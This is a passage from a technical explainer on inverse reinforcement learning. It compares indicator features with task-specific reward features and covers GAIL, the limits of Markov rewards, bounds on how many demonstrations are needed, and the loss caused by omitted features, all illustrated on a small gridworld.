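As the penalty $\lambda$ rises, the rewards drop to zero one at a time. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the value at which the last one reaches zero, and suggest setting $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest reward that still explains some of the expert's behavior. In the corridor, this puts a single reward in the last cell, which is what most people would guess from watching the expert.

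The same preference for rewards with many zeros would be misleading for the walker, because the true reward is nonzero in 24 of the 25 cells. A designer who uses indicators to avoid assumptions about the expert still has to make one here by adopting this preference.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 by 16 grid, with 256 rewards to find and the expert's action given for every cell. Solving the problem took 1.65 seconds. The learned reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional. The best policy under the learned reward agreed with the expert in 94 percent of cells. The inequalities require the expert's action to be optimal in every cell but allow ties, which presumably account for the other 6 percent.

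### Matching the expert's visits one by one

With state-action indicators, the feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tries to match are the occupancy measure. To match them, the learner has to make each move in each cell with the same discounted frequency as the expert.

This is much stricter than matching distance and wetness. The walker's route goes round the top of the wet patch, and its mirror image goes round the bottom. Both have a distance total of 19.52 and a wetness total of 0, so a learner with only those two features can't tell them apart. The walker's route uses eight state-action pairs before reaching the target, and the mirror image shares only the first and last. With state-action indicators, the distance between the two routes' feature expectations is about 2.47, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would reject the mirror image. The extra strictness achieves nothing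 here because the walker has no preference between top and bottom, but it would matter if the bottom route passed a dangerous dog that the designer didn't know about.

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe feature matching as a worst case over a class $\mathcal C$ of possible cost functions, where a cost is a negative reward:

$$\delta(\pi,\pi_E)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\Big(E_\pi\big[\text{total cost}\big]-E_{\pi_E}\big[\text{total cost}\big]\Big).$$

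If $\delta$ is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every cost function in the class. For weighted sums of features with weight vectors of length at most 1, $\delta$ is the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. A small class contains few cost functions that could distinguish the learner from the expert. Ho and colleagues remark that a class large enough to distinguish any two patterns of visits would make exact imitation possible.

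Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what happens with the largest possible class, in which every state-action pair has its own unrestricted cost. They use a theorem from Syed and colleagues, which states that an occupancy measure $x$ belongs to only one policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

A learner that matches the expert's occupancies has copied the expert's policy in every state the expert visits. Ho and Ermon prove that if a method infers costs by maximum causal entropy with no penalty on their size, the soft-optimal policy for those costs has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The method sets the cost of each state-action pair so that the learner's occupancy of that pair matches the expert's.

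Exact matching is a problem when data are limited. One demonstration visits 9 of the grid's 25 cells and uses 8 of its 100 state-action pairs, not counting moves at the target. The estimated occupancy of every other pair outside the target is zero, so a learner that matches the estimate must never use those pairs. Ho and Ermon point out that the learner would avoid them only because data are missing, not because the expert dislikes them. If the walker sometimes slipped into a neighboring cell, there might be no policy that matches the estimate. Abbeel and Ng note that averages from a finite number of demonstrations need not be the feature expectations of any policy.

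Ho and Ermon kept the large class of costs but dropped the requirement of an exact match. Their method, GAIL, alternates between training a neural network to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and adjusting the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. They compared it with behavior cloning and with two methods that used linear costs, on nine simulated control tasks. The linear methods mostly came close to the expert on the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole, but did worse than a random policy on the four-legged Ant robot. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance and matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, where cloning never got above 60 percent. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching with an arm.

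These results support flexible rewards for imitation, but not tables of indicators. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so training it on one pair also changes its estimates for nearby pairs, whereas an indicator's weight affects only its own pair. The linear methods might also have done better with other features, since Ho and Ermon say such methods usually fail to imitate the expert unless the features are designed very carefully. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls GAIL "fundamentally an imitation algorithm" because it constrains where the policy goes. A learner can imitate the expert without finding a reward that makes sense in states the expert never visited.

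### The number of weights

A robot arm with seven joints needs far more indicators than the grid. If a designer divides each joint's range into 10 bins, the arm has $10^7$ (10 million) possible positions and needs a state indicator for each. If each joint can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still, there are $3^7=2{,}187$ combined actions and about 22 billion state-action indicators.

With $d$ variables and $b$ bins for each, there are $b^d$ states. Doubling the number of bins per joint multiplies the arm's number of states by 128. If the designer also records each joint's speed in 10 bins, the number of states rises to 100 trillion. A task-specific feature, such as the distance from the hand to a cup, needs one weight in all cases.

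An arm that moved to a new position every tenth of a second would need more than 11 days to visit all 10 million once, and about 69 years to try every action in every position. The computation is also difficult. The linear program uses the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per state. This matrix has 65,536 entries for the 16 by 16 grid and 100 trillion for the arm. Ho and colleagues timed Syed and colleagues' method, a different linear program with a variable for every state-action pair. It took an average of 10 minutes on a grid with 65,536 states, and the arm has about 150 times as many.

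Continuous states, such as joint angles, cannot all be listed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions one adaptation of the linear program, which imposes its inequalities only at a large sample of states.

### One feature for each region

A designer can reduce the number of weights by using one indicator per region instead of one per state, as Abbeel and Ng did on their 128 by 128 grid. Distance bins are also region indicators.

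All states in a region share a weight, so the features can express only one reward for the whole region. The value with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between the highest and lowest true rewards in the region, and that error is half the difference between them. The largest such error over all regions is the representation error, which is the largest gap at any state between the true reward and the closest reward the features can express.

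If the designer of the walker's grid uses the five columns as regions, column 3 contains rewards from −23 to −4, so the representation error is 9.5. Every route to the target crosses column 3, and the learner can't represent the difference between crossing it through a wet cell and through a dry one. Splitting column 3 into its wet and dry cells reduces the representation error to 1 and adds one weight. But to draw that boundary, the designer has to know that water might matter, which is also what they would need to know to supply a wetness feature.

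Designers can also combine indicators with task-specific features. The taxi and Google Maps researchers did this by giving individual road segments their own weights. These weights are most useful on roads that many drivers use.

### How general is a fully general reward?

Abbeel and Ng's phrase is correct for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but some of what people want depends on other things.

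The state may leave out something that matters to the expert. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a snake that chases food on a 48 by 48 grid. Each time the snake eats, new food appears in a random cell, so the snake may turn left in one cell on one trip and right in the same cell on the next. If the state records only the snake's position, these actions conflict, and the linear program is likely to return zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues avoid this conflict by cutting the demonstration at each meal and learning a separate reward for each piece. Adding the food's position to the state would also remove the conflict, but it would increase the number of states from 2,304 to about 5.3 million.

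A second limit is that these rewards cannot depend on history. A reward that ignores everything before the current step is called a Markov reward, and every reward built from state or state-action indicators is one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each of these three types, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

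One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose that the agent visits the states in turn whatever it does. The value of a policy is then $x_a+y_b$, where $x_a$ comes from choosing action $a$ in the first state and $y_b$ from choosing $b$ in the second. The acceptable policies are $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, but

$$(x_1+y_2)+(x_2+y_1)=(x_1+y_1)+(x_2+y_2).$$

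The two acceptable policies together have the same value as the two unacceptable ones together, so they can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. No choice of weights can fix this, since state-action indicators cover every possible $x$ and $y$.

Another example is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, whether left, right, up or down. A reward that depends only on the current cell and move cannot penalize a turn, because identifying a turn also requires knowing the previous move.

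This limit also affects imitation. Suppose an expert who follows the rule starts from a random cell each day and goes right on half of the days and up on the others. Most cells then appear in the data with both moves. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure with a single policy has to choose between right and up afresh in each cell, so its paths zigzag even though it uses every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does.

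Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the test computes how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. A linear program then searches for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbors. They ran the test on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

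Skalse and Abate studied aims that people are more likely to have, starting with those that involve several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies correctly only if the aim amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. For example, a walker might want above all to stay dry and care about distance only to break ties. No matter how large the penalty for getting wet, a policy with a slightly shorter route and a small enough chance of getting wet will score better than one that always stays dry. A weighted sum also fails for a nurse who wants the worse-off of two patients to do as well as possible, because the right choice depends on which patient has had more help so far.

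Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Someone may prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has totals that follow such a curve over all possible trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the person has already earned, and a Markov reward doesn't account for that.

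Skalse and Abate's third group concerns what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. On a known map, a designer can find the cells from which the agent cannot return and penalize them using only state indicators. If someone then locks a door, the set of those cells changes and the old weights are wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses an aim of this kind in every environment.

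How much these results matter depends on what the reward is for. Both papers count a ranking task as expressed only if the reward puts the policies in the right order. Skalse and Abate require this because a computer rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. A designer who only wants to reproduce one deterministic expert in one environment can ignore most of these results.

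Adding the relevant history to the state removes some of the limits. If the state includes the walker's previous move, a reward can penalize turns, but the grid then needs 125 states instead of 25, because the previous move can be any of four moves or "no move yet". A rule that depends on the exact sequence of the last ten moves needs more than 26 million states.

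## How the number of features sets the number of demonstrations needed

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tries to match the expert's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging over demonstrations. Each extra feature adds another average that could be wrong. Several theorems give a number of demonstrations large enough to keep all the averages accurate, and a more recent theorem gives a limit that no method can beat.

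### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Suppose the expert's route varies from day to day, so the feature totals vary too. Abbeel and Ng find a sufficient number of demonstrations, $m$, in three steps.

1. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$ puts it between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $m$ independent numbers in this range is likely to be from its true mean. If $\hat\mu_i$ is the estimate for feature $i$ and $\mu_{E,i}$ the true value, then
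$$P\big((1-\gamma)\,|\hat\mu_i-\mu_{E,i}|>\tau\big)\le 2e^{-2\tau^2m}.$$
2. The chance that at least one of $k$ estimates is off by more than $\tau$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2k\,e^{-2\tau^2m}$. This is the union bound.
3. The algorithm's guarantee depends on the length of the whole error vector, and $k$ errors of equal size make a vector $\sqrt k$ times as long as one of them. Half of the permitted loss $\varepsilon$ goes to estimation and half to the algorithm's stopping rule, so each estimate must be within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$. That means $\tau=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$.

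Setting the chance of failure to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With this many demonstrations, the learner's value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the expert's, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The $k$ in front comes from the third step, and the $k$ inside the logarithm comes from the second.

For the five-by-five grid with $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations for the two features distance and wetness, 34,500 for the 25 state indicators and 166,000 for the 100 state-action indicators. Rewards in this theorem are at most 1 in size, so no policy is worth more than 10, and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of that.

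These guarantees cover the worst case, so fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice. Hoeffding's inequality allows for feature totals that jump between 0 and 10 from one demonstration to the next, but the walker takes the same route every time on a grid without randomness, so a single demonstration gives the exact feature expectations for any choice of features. For the highway experiment, Abbeel and Ng estimated 15 feature expectations from one two-minute drive in each style.

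The formula is more useful as a guide to what increases the amount of data needed. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of demonstrations. Cutting the chance of failure, $\delta$, by a factor of ten has a much smaller effect. With two features, reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number from 1,750 to about 2,670. The length of each demonstration matters little, because discounting gives late steps almost no weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, cutting every demonstration off after 44 steps changes each feature total by less than 0.1.

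### A bound that grows with the logarithm

Syed and Schapire prove a bound with no $k$ in front:

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is $\varepsilon/3$ if the learner plans perfectly and the features can express the true reward. Because their weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, an error in the feature expectations changes a policy's estimated value by a weighted average of the $k$ separate errors, and an average can't be larger than its largest member. Keeping each error small is enough, and the factor of $\sqrt k$ in the third step above disappears.

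For the same three sets of features, the number is now about 7,900, 12,400 and 14,900. With two features this is higher than the earlier figure, because dividing $\varepsilon$ by 3 multiplies the number by nine, but with ten or more features it is lower. Doubling the number of features adds about 1,250 demonstrations, whether the designer starts with 5 features or 5,000. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm, the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms. If so, the improvement comes from a tighter analysis rather than a better learning algorithm.

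Indicators can still increase the number of demonstrations needed, because both theorems assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. A designer can always meet this condition by dividing the reward by a constant, but this also shrinks the differences between policies, so $\varepsilon$ has to shrink too.

The walker's 25 indicator weights add up to 140 in absolute value. With wetness and distance divided by 6, the task-specific weights are −20 and −6, which add up to 26 in absolute value. In the original units, the expert's route is better than the direct one by about 5.7. Dividing this advantage by each sum gives 0.22 for the two task-specific features and 0.04 for the indicators. To guarantee that the learner loses less than this advantage, $\varepsilon$ must be below the figure for the features it uses. Since the bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, it is $(140/26)^2\approx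 29$ times as large for the indicators, before including the effect of the logarithm.

A reward of size up to 1 at every state-action pair can have weights that add up to $|S||A|$. Dividing the weights by that sum multiplies Syed and Schapire's bound by $(|S||A|)^2$.

### Estimating the whole occupancy measure

For indicators, a bound that grows with the square of the number of pairs is looser than necessary. The discounted visits in any demonstration add up to exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$, a fact the general bounds don't use. With it, the same two inequalities give a bound that grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

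There are $K=|S||A|$ state-action pairs, and $\hat x$ is the learner's estimate of the expert's occupancy measure $x_E$. The distance between two occupancy measures is the sum of their absolute differences over all pairs. If every reward is between $-1$ and $1$, two policies whose occupancies are $\varepsilon$ apart differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. The learner picks the policy whose occupancies are closest to $\hat x$. If $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x_E$, the learner's occupancies are also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and so within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.

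It remains to make $\hat x$ that accurate. Since $\hat x$ and $x_E$ have the same sum, the overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the total error is twice the overestimate on the set of pairs where $\hat x$ is too high. For any one set of pairs, $1-\gamma$ times the discounted visits to the set lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Nobody knows in advance which set will be the overestimated one, so the union bound has to cover all $2^K$ of them. The chance that any set's scaled average is too high by more than $\tau$ is at most $2^K e^{-2\tau^2m}$. Setting $\tau=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/4$ and solving gives

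$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\Big(K\ln 2+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

Because the logarithm of $2^K$ is proportional to $K$, the bound again grows linearly with $K$. For the grid's 100 state-action pairs, it is about 57,800 demonstrations. That is far below the 166,000 from Abbeel and Ng's formula, even though this bound covers every reward of size up to 1 and theirs covers only rewards with small total weight. For the seven-joint robot arm, which has 22 billion pairs, the bound is about 12 trillion demonstrations.

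Learning takes fewer demonstrations when the expert keeps to a small part of the state space. Pairs that the expert never uses don't count toward $K$, because their estimate is zero, which is correct. The demonstrations still have to cover the states the expert visits, including the rare ones. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* uses a union bound to limit the probability of missing any of them. If the expert visits $n_E$ different states, and each demonstration has at least probability $p$ of including any given one, then $N$ demonstrations miss at least one state with probability at most $n_E(1-p)^N$.

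Suppose that the walker goes round the bottom of the wet patch on one day in 20 and round the top on the others. The two routes cover 14 cells in total. By this bound, 110 demonstrations are enough to be 95 percent sure of seeing all 14. Only 59 are needed, because the five rare cells always appear together and the union bound treats them as five separate risks. A learner that uses only distance and wetness doesn't need to see both routes, because their totals are the same.

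That saving, like all these bounds, depends on the learner knowing the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch the case where the learner has to estimate them from the same demonstrations. The number of demonstrations that suffices then has a term that grows with $|S|^3|A|$, however few features there are. Even on the small grid, $|S|^3|A|$ is 62,500. A short list of features therefore saves the most data when the learner can get the transitions from a map, a simulator or its own practice.

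### Rounds of planning

More features also require more rounds of planning. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the number of rounds grows slightly faster than $k$. Syed and Schapire reduce it to $\frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}$, which is still about 18,700 rounds for 100 features and the settings above.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognized the projection algorithm as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a much older optimization method. Frank–Wolfe minimizes a function over a set by repeatedly solving a simpler, linear problem over the same set. Here the function is the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, and the linear problem is planning with a fixed reward. Known results about Frank–Wolfe therefore remove the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds.

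Zahavy and colleagues then add "away steps", which take weight off policies that entered the mixture early and no longer help. The squared distance now shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\rho t}$ after $t$ rounds, with

$$\rho=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2C^2}{8k},$$

where $C$ depends on the shape of the set of feature expectations that policies can reach. Each further tenfold improvement takes about the same number of rounds, whereas the earlier guarantees need a hundred times as many rounds to make $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller. The rate still gets worse as $k$ grows. In tests on a five-by-five grid and a driving simulator, away steps clearly reduced the error faster. They do nothing for the number of demonstrations, for which the paper uses the same Hoeffding and union-bound argument as before.

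### Regions on a 128 by 128 grid

Abbeel and Ng tested how much a shorter list of features helps on their grid of 16,384 cells. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, each with its own indicator. Every region had a 10 percent chance of a positive reward, so about six regions had one in a typical run. The walker started in a random cell, and its moves failed 30 percent of the time, sending it in a random direction.

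One version of the learner used all 64 indicators. Another used only the indicators for regions that had a reward, but was not given the size of each reward. Both did well with only a few demonstrations, and the second needed fewer. Under the worst-case formula, however, coming within a tenth of the largest possible value takes about 100,000 demonstrations with 64 features and 6,600 with six.

Copying the expert cell by cell took far more data than either version, because it had to learn each of the 16,384 cells separately. The experimenters also tried two copying methods that used one rule for each region, choosing either the expert's most common action there or a random action drawn with the expert's frequencies. With little data, these did better than copying cell by cell, but they never reached the expert's performance. The regions described the reward well but not the policy, because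 a good route to a reward requires different moves in different parts of a region.

The experiment provides limited evidence about indicators. No version of the reward learner had a separate feature for each cell, so the experiment compares 64 features with about six. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy the algorithm produced. Someone without access to the true reward would have needed another way to identify that policy.

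### Faster rates for soft-optimal experts

A bound on what is sufficient can't prove that a long list of features really needs more data, since a cleverer argument might lower it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply a bound in the other direction as well. They study maximum causal entropy methods with $d$ features, $n$ demonstrations and a fixed number of steps. Their soft-optimal policy has an extra parameter $\beta$ that sets how random the expert is:

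$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the learner's. This number is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Leaving out constants, a logarithm and a term that vanishes faster, they prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{expert, learner})\;\lesssim\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{expert, best possible fit})+\frac{d_\star}{\beta n}.$$

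The effective dimension $d_\star$ compares how much the feature totals vary between demonstrations with how strongly the learner's objective responds to changes in the weights. If the expert is soft-optimal for some weighted sum of the features, and every action has only one possible outcome, then $d_\star=\beta d$ and the last term is $d/n$. Learning 100 weights instead of 2 then takes 50 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

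Chance events make $d_\star$ larger. If gusts of wind push the walker about, the total distance varies for reasons unrelated to what the walker wants, and a learner that matches totals has to average out this noise. Maximum likelihood avoids the problem in principle because it uses only the walker's choices, and its effective dimension corresponds to $d$ alone. On a finite set of demonstrations, maximum likelihood coincides with feature matching only when outcomes are certain. With random outcomes, it can also be much harder to compute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-state example in which the average of two reward functions fits a demonstration worse than either one does, so a search that always moves toward a better fit may get stuck. They leave open whether any method can be both data-efficient and practical to compute in such cases.

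"Fast" here refers to the KL divergence. Halving it takes twice as many demonstrations, while halving $\varepsilon$ in the older bounds takes four times as many. But KL divergence behaves like a squared error, and the bound that connects it to lost reward contains its square root, so for a typical soft-optimal expert, halving the lost reward still takes about four times as many demonstrations.

The rate applies only after a minimum number of demonstrations. This minimum is larger when some direction in the space of weights has little effect on behavior. Indicators are likely to raise it, since a weight on a cell that the expert almost never enters hardly affects what the expert does. A second version of the theorem has no minimum but has larger constants. Neither version requires the expert to visit every state often, and weights that have no effect on behavior are not counted in the dimension.

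The lower bound is on the squared error in the weights, counting errors only as far as they affect behavior. It holds even if the expert's weights are already known to within a small neighborhood. For any method and large enough $n$, there is an expert in this neighborhood for which the method's error is at least $c\,\beta d/n$ with probability at least one half. The proof packs at least $8^d$ candidate weight vectors so close together that $n$ demonstrations aren't enough to tell them apart reliably. Each extra feature multiplies the number of candidates by eight, which is why the bound grows in proportion to $d$.

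This result shows how the error grows, but the constant $c$ in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the result can't be used to decide how many demonstrations to collect. It assumes that the expert is exactly soft-optimal for the given features. It matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when every action has a deterministic outcome, but a gap remains when outcomes are random.

The upper bound still holds when the features can't reproduce the expert's behavior, for example because one is missing, but its first term is then above zero and more data can't remove it. Suppose that with $n$ demonstrations, two features have a permanent error of 0.1 and a further error of $2/n$, while 100 indicators have no permanent error and an error of $100/n$. The two features give the smaller error below 980 demonstrations, and the indicators do above 980.

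### When cloning needs less data

Behavior cloning doesn't use reward features, so their number can't affect how much data it needs. What counts instead is how hard the expert's policy is to learn as a classification problem. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, bound the reward that a clone loses if, at each of $H$ steps, it disagrees with the expert's action at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the loss is at most

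$$2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,H^2R_{\max}\ \text{ for any expert,}\qquad 4\epsilon H^3R_{\max}+\Delta\ \text{ for an expert }\Delta\text{ below optimal.}$$

Over 10 steps with rewards of at most 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an error rate of 1 in 40,000 for an arbitrary expert, but 1 in 4,000 for an optimal one. Good experts are easier to copy because some disagreements with them are harmless. For example, if an optimal expert chooses between two moves with equal probability, both moves must be optimal, so a clone that always makes the first one differs from the expert half the time but loses no reward.

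Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare reward learning with cloning. When outcomes are certain and the model fits the expert, reward learning with $d$ reward features has an error of order $d/n$. Cloning has the same rate if the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities are, apart from normalization, weighted sums of $d$ features. The better choice is therefore the method that needs fewer features to describe the expert. The walker's reward needs two weights, but a table of action probabilities needs 75 numbers, since three of the four probabilities in each of 25 cells are free. If a walker instead follows arrows painted on the floor, the policy needs one feature, and a reward built from distance and wetness may not be able to explain it.

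A full table of indicators removes the difference between learning a reward and cloning the policy. Suppose the learner has a separate weight for every move from every cell at every time step, or 100 weights per step. Reward changes that don't affect behavior account for 25 of them. The remaining 75 match the number of free entries in the table of action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such rewards, once those harmless changes are set aside, correspond one to one with soft-optimal policies. On a grid where moves are deterministic, fitting the reward table is the same problem as fitting the clone. One reward that solves it is $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the cloned policy multiplied by $\beta$.

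Reward learning keeps one advantage when a weighted sum of the features expresses the reward that matters, because the learner then only has to get the feature totals right, not the whole distribution over trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the lost reward in this case by the error in the feature totals plus a term for the randomness that $\beta$ adds. They contrast this with known worst cases for continuous actions, such as steering angles, where the errors of common cloning methods grow exponentially with the number of steps. A reward learner that knows the transitions can predict which states its policy would reach, so it avoids that growth if there are enough demonstrations to estimate the totals.

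## What happens when a feature the expert cares about is missing

The guarantees for reward learning assume that a weighted sum of the learner's features can express the expert's reward, at least approximately. On the five-by-five grid, a designer who includes the distance to the target but omits wetness breaks this assumption.

Without discounting, the distances add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 on the direct route and 26 on the best route round the wet patch. If each cell of distance carries a penalty of 1, the detour adds 16 to the distance penalty, so the expert takes it only if the penalty for a wet cell is more than 16. Discounting with $\gamma=0.9$ lowers this threshold to about 13. The expert's penalty for a wet cell is 20.

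A learner with distance as its only feature has one weight to choose. If the weight is negative, the best policy is the direct route, which has the smallest possible discounted distance total, 9.05. If the weight is positive, the best policy is to walk to a far corner and stay there, which gives the largest possible total, 57.1. The expert's total of 19.52 lies between the two, so the expert's route is optimal only if the weight is zero, which makes every route optimal.

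Dividing the distance into bins doesn't help. The expert's second cell is three moves from the target, and four moves later, after going up and across the top, the expert is again three moves away. If a reward that depends only on distance makes those four moves worth taking once, it makes them worth taking again, and the walker can repeat the same distances forever by going up and down column 2. Any such reward that makes the detour better than the direct route therefore makes never reaching the target better still.

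Abbeel and Ng's algorithm doesn't report a problem here. It starts with the direct route, tries the far corner next, and then stops because no weight on distance makes the expert better than both. The mixture that matches the expert's distance total takes the direct route 78 percent of the time and stays in the corner the other 22 percent. Its true value is about −32.2, which is worse than the −25.2 the walker would get by ignoring the demonstration and always taking the direct route. The expert's value is −19.5.

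Maximum causal entropy fails differently, by fitting a negative weight weak enough that a soft-optimal walker accumulates the same distance total as the expert. This makes the expert look like someone who wants to reach the target but wanders on the way.

Adding the wet feature fixes all of these problems because the reward can then penalize wet cells. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm found a large enough penalty from the same single demonstration.

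### How much reward the learner can lose

If the features almost express the true reward, the learner loses little. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as $w\cdot\phi(s)$ plus a leftover term, and state that the learner's loss is at most proportional to the largest leftover in any state. With the best choice of weights, this largest leftover is the representation error, the same measure as for region indicators:

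$$\varepsilon_R=\min_w\max_s\,|R(s)-w\cdot\phi(s)|.$$

At each step, the closest reward the features can express is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$. The discount factors add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the value of any policy is off by at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. A comparison between the learner and the expert involves two values, which doubles the error. Syed and Schapire include exactly this term in their guarantee:

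$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi_E)-\varepsilon-\frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ covers the errors from limited data and imperfect planning. Suppose that distance and wetness explain the walker's reward to within 0.1 in every cell. The extra loss is then at most 2 with $\gamma=0.9$, but it could be 20 with $\gamma=0.99$, since small errors have longer to accumulate.

For a learner without the wet feature, the bound is useless because it allows a larger loss than the walker can incur. The closest reward this learner can represent subtracts 3.5 for each cell of distance. That penalizes the far corners by 15 too much and the middle wet cell by 15 too little, so the representation error is 15 and the bound allows a loss of up to 300. The walker's worst possible behavior is to step back and forth between two wet cells forever, which is only about 169 worse than the expert's route.

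The bound also tells us nothing once the representation error reaches half the range of the rewards. The bound is then at least the range divided by $1-\gamma$, and no two policies can differ in value by more than that. The walker's rewards run from −23 to 0, so this happens at an error of 11.5.

Another weakness is that $\varepsilon_R$ depends on the worst state, whether or not anyone goes there. Suppose the only wet cell is the top left corner. Using distance as the only feature then gives a representation error of 10, so the bound allows a loss of up to 200. But the learner loses nothing, because the best route never goes near the corner.

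Even an error in the states that matter can be harmless if it doesn't change the decision. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives an example of a learner that chooses between two actions but can only represent the first as three times as rewarding as the second. The true rewards are 20 and 18. The closest representable pair is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap between the actions, but every positive estimate correctly ranks the first action higher. That learner observes rewards rather than demonstrations, but the same argument about representation applies.

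### What optimization does to an omitted feature

The loss can be much more serious when the attributes the reward includes compete for resources with those it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a reward that increases with some of the attributes people care about and leaves out the others. They prove that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could increase the reward by shifting resources from that attribute to one the reward includes.

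The walker's grid doesn't have this structure. Without a wetness feature, the walker is indifferent to water, and it gets wet once because the shortest route happens to go through water. A robot that serves drinks comes closer to fitting the theorem, because if its reward counts speed but not spills, it can always go a little faster by being less careful.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot feeds a person, with the reward learned from comparisons between trajectories rather than from demonstrations. When the learner could observe everything the comparisons depended on, the resulting policy succeeded 97.3 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the state of the food, success fell to 4 percent, and the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. The learned reward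 put too much weight on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. It also put weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which had no bearing on the true reward. These features gained weight because they varied with the missing one.

Including every feature the expert cares about is not enough to prevent bad outcomes, because the learner still has to combine the features into a reward correctly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and finds conditions under which the agent's values can still lead to catastrophe.

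### Teaching risk

The representation error does not depend on how the learner uses the features it has. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) assume in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* that the learner matches the expert on every feature it can see, and work out how much less reward than the expert it can still get.

In their model, the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, with $w^*$ scaled to length 1. The learner sees $A\phi(s)$ instead of $\phi(s)$, where $A$ is a matrix that might delete some features or blend several into one. Let $v$ be the difference between two policies' feature expectations. If $Av=0$, the two policies look identical to the learner, however different they really are. The teaching risk is the largest difference in true reward that an invisible difference of length 1 can make:

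$$\rho(A;w^*)=\max_{Av=0,\;\|v\|\le1}w^*\cdot v.$$

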